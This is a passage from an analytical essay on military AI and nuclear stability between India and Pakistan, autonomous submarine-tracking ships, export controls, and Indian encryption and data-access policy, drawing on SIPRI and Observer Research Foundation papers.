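Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan researcher, says ballistic missiles would take less than ten minutes to fly between the South Asian rivals. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that leaders of neighbouring countries may hesitate to use nuclear weapons because the fallout could drift back over their own country, but they also have less time to work out whether an attack is real.

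The fighting in 2025 gave an example that didn't depend on AI. On 10 May India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political interest in making the danger sound serious, but an attack near a nuclear headquarters is easy to misread however much time there is to judge it. Chernavskikh and Palayer call this overlap between conventional and nuclear forces "entanglement", and warn that AI could make it more dangerous by making conventional attacks seem more likely to succeed.

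AI could also shorten the time leaders take to decide. An army that plans and moves faster puts pressure on its opponent to do the same. Software that recommends a response can make an officer more likely to act, especially if the officer can't see the basis for the recommendation. If the software only sorted information, the officer would have more of the few minutes available to think.

Topychkanov considers false alarms one of the two most immediate risks from military AI in the region, because India and Pakistan would be relying on immature warning systems with no time to check the data. The other is autonomous vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since an adversary couldn't tell which kind was coming.

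False alarms are hard to eliminate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real nuclear attack in any year is one in a thousand. Over a thousand years, there would be about a thousand false alarms and one real one. Making the system better at detecting real missiles would hardly change this ratio. Engineers would have to reduce false alarms, and officers would have to remember how rare real attacks are, which is hardest during a crisis.

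Pakistan faced something like this in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew for several minutes and crashed in Pakistan's Punjab province. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, but the same mistake during the fighting three years later might have looked like an attack.

Better sensors could prevent some of these errors. Topychkanov suggests that AI could help China, India and Pakistan interpret satellite images of each other's forces correctly, perhaps under an agreement to share aerial monitoring. Sial expects AI to improve Pakistan's early warning and its knowledge of where its own weapons are. But India could use the same satellite images to confirm that Pakistan's launchers are still in their garrisons and to target them. Sensors are most reassuring when both sides have them and neither can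 use them to destroy the other's weapons.

### How worried the SIPRI authors were

The contributors to the South Asia volume did not expect AI to cause a nuclear war in the foreseeable future. They found India's military use of AI modest and Pakistan's even less visible, and Roy found no clear sign that India would soon build machine learning into its most critical systems. But most thought AI in the two countries' nuclear forces could affect strategic stability, and most wanted governments to start reducing the risk. They disagreed about how, with some preferring a binding treaty and others a regional dialogue.

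Their reassurance is now dated, because it rested partly on how little military AI either country had in 2019. India and Pakistan have since fought with large numbers of drones, and AI has become far more capable. Boulanin and colleagues gave a more lasting reason for reassurance, arguing that AI alone was unlikely to trigger nuclear use because political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. But that is not reassuring for India and Pakistan, because relations between them are poor.

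Sial did not think that Pakistan would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, and she argued that people should never give up that decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that by 2025 just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep it under human control. But that control is only formal if a president has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation. Governments have not agreed on what human control requires in practice, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

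### A ship that follows submarines

ACTUV, the Pentagon's unmanned submarine tracker, was designed for shallow waters and had an endurance of 60 to 90 days. Mohanty uses it to show that autonomous systems were moving beyond defence, but he doesn't mention that some submarines carry nuclear weapons.

Submarines are useful for retaliation because an enemy can't easily find them. India commissioned its second submarine built to carry nuclear ballistic missiles in August 2024. Pakistan has none, but it has tested a cruise missile with a range of 450 km for its ordinary submarines. It presents this missile as a way to retaliate from the sea.

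A submarine with that missile has to come within 450 km of its target. If the target is on a straight coast, the submarine could hide in a half-circle of about 320,000 square kilometres. India has tested a submarine-launched missile with a range of about 3,500 km, which would make the area 60 times as large, although land and shallow water would take up some of it. Pakistan's submarines would therefore have much less room to hide than India's, and part of that room is the shallow water off India's west coast, where a ship like ACTUV is meant to work.

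If India had a few of these unmanned ships and one detected a Pakistani submarine leaving Karachi, it could follow the submarine for an entire 50-day patrol and still have fuel left. A destroyer could do this too, but navies have few destroyers and many other uses for them. Pakistan is unlikely to have more than a few nuclear-armed submarines at sea at once, so a small fleet of unmanned ships might be able to follow them all.

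Even an unarmed ship could cause alarm, because it could report the submarine's position to armed aircraft. Pakistan's commanders would have to assume that they could lose the submarine in the first minutes of a war. They might respond by sending more submarines to sea, or by authorizing captains to fire if they lost contact with headquarters. In a crisis, they might feel pressure to use the missiles while they still could. India would face the same problem if China or Pakistan followed its submarines.

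The danger is still partly hypothetical. Following a quiet submarine for weeks is difficult, and an unmanned ship on the surface is easy to see, block or sink. The US Navy's research office took over the American prototype, *Sea Hunter*, in 2018, and the navy has since used it mainly to learn how to operate unmanned ships. Sial, writing about underwater drones, also thought the threat to submarines in South Asia might lie in the future. But India is working on some of the technology involved. In February 2025 it announced partnerships with American companies on autonomous maritime systems and on sonar that ships tow to detect submarines.

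Meegoda proposes an agreement on incidents at sea, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Topychkanov adds that it should cover autonomous weapons. It could, for instance, set a minimum distance between unmanned ships and submarines, or rules for what happens after a collision. India and Pakistan already have a few similar agreements. They have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of these facilities every January. They also warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, though not cruise missiles. Their senior military operations officers have a hotline, which they used to arrange the ceasefire of 10 May 2025.

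A wider agreement would have to include China. Pakistan would like nuclear arms control with India, but India is more concerned about China's arsenal than about Pakistan's, and China has shown no interest in exchanging nuclear weapons data with India.

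## Export controls, encryption and data held abroad

Mohanty expected India to import the autonomous weapons technology it couldn't yet build, mainly from the United States, which he called its "natural strategic ally" in the field. In his brief for the Observer Research Foundation, he complained that export control regimes like the Wassenaar Arrangement hinder Indian research on advanced weapons. He wanted India to help create an international regime "that permits the transfer of key LAWS technologies". His papers on encryption and police data describe related problems with India's dependence on American software and courts.

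### Did export controls hold India back?

In *Wassenaar Arrangement*, published in the same month as Mohanty's brief, his colleagues Rajagopalan and Biswas (2016) explain that the arrangement's members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides which exports to license. No member can veto another's sale, and members often sell listed goods to countries outside the group. If India couldn't buy something, it was usually because a particular government, often the American one, had refused to sell it. They thought joining would improve India's chances without guaranteeing access.

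If export controls hinder Indian research, then policy can constrain development after all, at least in India. Mohanty's best reply would be that controls can delay countries that are behind without stopping the leaders. The United States doesn't need a foreign licence to work on its own weapons, while an Indian laboratory may have to wait for an imported sensor or design one itself.

Rajagopalan and Biswas write that Western controls left the Soviet Union with such outdated equipment that in 1987 only 16 long-distance calls could cross its borders at once. They also mention that India developed advanced rocket engines after the West refused to supply them. In 1993 Russia, under American pressure, backed out of a promise to teach India how to make cryogenic engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuel and help launch heavy satellites. India first flew its own successfully in January 2014.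 Nobody knows how long the work would have taken with Russian help, but the refusal probably delayed India by years.

But a delay of years matters in an arms race. Controls that can slow India might also slow Pakistan or an armed group, so a government that fears these weapons has a reason to support controls. The permissive rules Mohanty wanted could help India's rivals too. He could answer that China, which he considered Pakistan's likeliest supplier, is not a member of Wassenaar, so stricter Wassenaar rules would mostly hurt India. That answer is reasonable, but it concerns which countries the controls cover and doesn't show that controls are useless.

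### Easier licences, with limits

India got much of what Mohanty had asked for within about two years. In June 2016 the United States recognised it as a "Major Defense Partner", and Congress wrote the status into law that December. India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 as its 42nd member.

In August 2018 the US Commerce Department gave India the most favourable level of access to a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. American companies can use it to ship many controlled goods without applying for a licence each time, if the buyer signs a statement accepting certain conditions. Most countries at that level belonged to all four main export control regimes, but India did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China opposed its membership.

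The exception doesn't cover goods the United States restricts because they could help someone build missiles. Most complete weapons need separate approval from the State Department. Australia and Britain have had a broad exemption from that requirement since 2024, but India has no equivalent. In February 2025 Modi and President Trump promised to review both countries' rules on arms transfers.

Access can also change with little warning. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies, but not India. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Rajagopalan and Biswas were right that membership would not guarantee access.

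Even a willing supplier may deliver late. India ordered 99 American engines for its Tejas fighter jet in 2021, and the first arrived in March 2025, about two years behind schedule, after the manufacturer had to restart a dormant production line. Mohanty's advice to import what India lacks and build the rest makes sense, but he says little about what India should do if the imports don't arrive.

### Forty-bit keys

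The American limit on encryption exports in the 1990s is a clearer example of a control that worked. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can test every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but it would need roughly 10²² years to test every key of 128 bits, the length India's central bank recommended in its first internet banking guidelines.

In *The Encryption Debate in India*, Mohanty writes that Indian companies weren't equipped to develop their own encryption software, and that experts suspect export controls contributed to this. He is right to present the link as speculation, because India also restricted the use of encryption, which gave Indian companies little reason to develop strong encryption for customers who couldn't freely use it. From 1999, internet providers' licences allowed customers to use keys of up to 40 bits. For anything longer, the provider needed permission and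 had to give the government the decryption keys. The government dropped this ceiling in 2013, more than a decade after the United States had lifted most of its own limits.

Foreign controls also didn't keep encryption from India's rivals. Mohanty recounts that during the 1999 Kargil conflict, the Indian army couldn't listen in on the Pakistani army's encrypted communications. India also worried that the security software it imported was weak, and that same year its defence research organisation issued a "red alert" about all network security software from the United States.

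### BlackBerry and the 90-day rule

India's first big dispute over encryption was with Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones. On 31 December 2007 the telecommunications department, which could not monitor messages on the phones, asked the company to stop its services in India. The pressure grew after the November 2008 attacks on Mumbai, in which the gunmen used BlackBerrys to talk to their handlers in Pakistan. The government demanded that the company move its servers to India and hand over its encryption keys. In 2010 the company agreed to put servers in India, and in 2012 it agreed to give the authorities readable copies of BlackBerry Messenger messages.

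Mohanty thinks this set a precedent for weakening a service through private pressure on its operator. He also suggests that the deal may have contributed to BlackBerry's decline in India, which seems doubtful, since the company was losing customers to the iPhone and Android phones almost everywhere. The deal left out the email system that BlackBerry sold to large companies, because those customers held the keys themselves and BlackBerry could not read their messages even under pressure.

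The government tried to get around this problem in September 2015 with a draft National Encryption Policy. Companies selling encryption products would have had to register them and submit working copies, and service providers would have had to sign an agreement with the government. Users would have had to keep plaintext, a readable copy of whatever they encrypted, for 90 days in case the police asked for it. A thief could have found those copies as easily as the police. The government withdrew the draft within days.

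In *'Going Dark' in India*, Mohanty argues that the 90-day rule would probably have violated Article 20(3) of the constitution, which protects accused people from being forced to testify against themselves. He relies on a 2010 Supreme Court judgment against the forced use of truth drugs and similar techniques in interrogations. The comparison is imperfect because people write their messages freely, usually before anyone has accused them. A court might therefore accept a duty to keep copies but refuse to make a suspect hand them over. Mohanty also objects that only a statute can create powers of search and seizure, and the draft was a government policy. This objection is simpler and probably stronger.

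He also objected on practical grounds that strict rules might drive out foreign communication services, on which Indians rely heavily, before Indian companies could match them. The police would then lose even the metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. On weapons, he similarly wanted India to keep access to foreign technology while it learned to make its own.

### Mohanty's alternative

Mohanty made six proposals for a new policy. Email providers and web browsers would have to use new keys for every session, so that someone who stole one key couldn't read old messages. Government communications would use 256-bit keys, and staff who handle sensitive data would need secure devices. Encryption companies would register with the government but wouldn't have to share their source code. A judge would have to approve every decryption request, whereas under Indian surveillance law officials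 can authorise interception themselves.

His sixth proposal, for "cryptographic envelopes", is the most original. The key that unlocks a phone would be encrypted in two layers, one that only the phone's manufacturer can remove and one that only a designated police agency can remove. If the police seized a locked phone and got a warrant, both parties would remove their layers and the phone could be opened. Neither could open it alone, and a hacker would have to steal both private keys.

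This method is safer than giving the government a master key, but it has some of the same weaknesses. Mohanty rejects key escrow, in which a third party stores copies of users' keys, because it puts the keys in one place. But this method still needs an envelope for every phone, and the two private keys that open the envelopes would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence agency. Most smartphones sold in India now carry Chinese brands, so Indian police would often need a Chinese company's help to open one. The method also works better for locked phones than for messaging apps that keep changing their keys.

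Mohanty generally thought governments should do less. The summary of an article he wrote with Samir Saran, listed among the Observer Research Foundation's encryption essays, favours "light government" on the grounds that legislation will always lag behind new inventions. He makes the same argument about autonomous weapons. But he also expected the new encryption policy to set market standards for 25 years, and several of his proposals are mandates.

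### Who wrote the message first?

By 2019 the argument had turned to WhatsApp, which then had over 200 million users in India. Mohanty reports that over two years, mobs had killed about 30 people after false rumours about child abductors spread on the app. In December 2018 the government proposed requiring messaging services to trace a message back to whoever first sent it.

End-to-end encryption makes it difficult for WhatsApp to trace forwarded messages. Suppose Asha sends Bilal a rumour and Bilal forwards it to Chitra. Asha's phone encrypts the text so that only Bilal's phone can read it, and WhatsApp's servers carry the encrypted version. When Bilal forwards the text, his phone encrypts it again with a different key. The two encrypted messages look unrelated, so WhatsApp can't tell from them that Chitra has received Asha's words.

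Mohanty concludes that tracing is not technologically feasible on such services. This is true of WhatsApp as it works now, but a company could redesign its app to attach the originator's identity to every message. V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposed something similar to an Indian court in 2019. WhatsApp still wouldn't need to read the messages, but anyone who showed one to the police could expose its author, who might be a whistleblower. According to the Daily Dot, WhatsApp's lawyers argued that the company would have to track every message because it can't predict which one the authorities will ask about. Tracing could also identify the wrong person, because someone who copied a rumour from a website would appear to have written it.

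In 2021 the government required messaging services with more than five million users in India to be able to trace messages. An order to trace a message must come from a court or an authorised official and concern a serious offence. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court. The government replied that a foreign company can't claim free speech rights that belong to citizens, and that if WhatsApp had no way to trace messages, it should develop one. In 2024 WhatsApp said it would have to leave India if the court enforced the rule, according to a Rest of World report quoted in ArnoldIT's *Encryption Battles Continue* (2024). Rediff's *US raises concerns over India's data protection, internet shutdown policies* (2026) reports that the United States was still objecting to the wider set of 2021 internet rules in April 2026.

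Mohanty later became a public policy manager at WhatsApp, according to the online author note to *Hitting Refresh* (Mohanty and Srikumar, 2017). He wrote both of his encryption papers before that, while at the think tank.

### Evidence in American hands

*Hitting Refresh* deals with cases in which a company has a readable copy of a message but American law forbids it to give the copy to Indian police. Indian police usually began by invoking Section 91 of the criminal procedure code, which let them demand any document they needed for an investigation. (A new code replaced it in 2024 but kept the power.) American companies may answer such demands with basic subscriber details. They can't hand over the content of messages without a warrant based on probable cause, as a later report from the Observer Research Foundation explains. Google received 3,843 requests from India in the first half of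 2017 and refused to provide data in 46% of cases, according to Sharma (2019), in *US pressure threatens to weaken data-localisation mandate in India's landmark data-protection bill*.

To get the content, the police have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty between the two countries. The Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bangalore where Mohanty was once an intern, described the route in a 2018 report:

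1. The investigator obtains a summons or warrant, with a covering letter from an Indian court.
2. India's home ministry sends the request to the US Department of Justice, either directly or through the Indian embassy.
3. The department checks that the request meets the treaty's terms and gives it to a federal prosecutor.
4. The prosecutor asks a federal judge for a warrant.
5. The company hands over the data, which goes back to the investigator through both governments.

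An average request took between ten months and two years. Mohanty and Srikumar, who drew on interviews with Indian investigators, policymakers and companies, blame the delays on police who lack training in drafting requests and on reviewing offices that are often short of staff. The Centre for Internet and Society adds that Indian law has no equivalent of probable cause, so officers may not know what an American judge needs. They have to explain why an account is likely to contain evidence of the crime, so a request that shows only that a suspect has a Gmail account will probably fail. If the Americans send a request back, the process starts again.

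The two reports disagree about whether police must go to court to start a treaty request. Mohanty and Srikumar say they need not, while the Centre for Internet and Society cites a home ministry letter that requires a court's covering letter. The Centre seems to be right about the written rule, though practice may differ.

Mohanty and Srikumar suggest short-term and long-term reforms to make the process more efficient. Their diagnosis implies a need for better training and more staff, which would reduce the number of rejected requests. But even a perfect request would have to pass through two governments and a court. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) later argued that the treaties needed structural reform because they couldn't handle the number of requests or work as fast as police expected.

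In March 2018, seven months after *Hitting Refresh* appeared, Congress created a faster route with the CLOUD Act. The act allows the United States to make agreements that let another country's police send orders for data in serious cases straight to American companies. By 2025 only Britain and Australia had such agreements in force. The US attorney general must first certify that the other country protects privacy and civil liberties, and a judge or another independent authority must be able to review its orders. India would have trouble meeting the second condition because its officials approve each other's surveillance requests. Mohanty's 2016 proposal that a judge approve every decryption request would therefore also help India get data from abroad.

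India has also considered requiring companies to store data on Indian servers. Mohanty warned in 2019 that this would raise costs and give police more access to private data without more oversight. It might not solve the problem, because an American company remains subject to American law wherever its servers are. Neither local storage nor a faster treaty process would let police read an end-to-end encrypted message if the company never had a readable copy.

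Mohanty does not appear to have published anything on the UN expert groups that discuss norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, or on how international law applies there.
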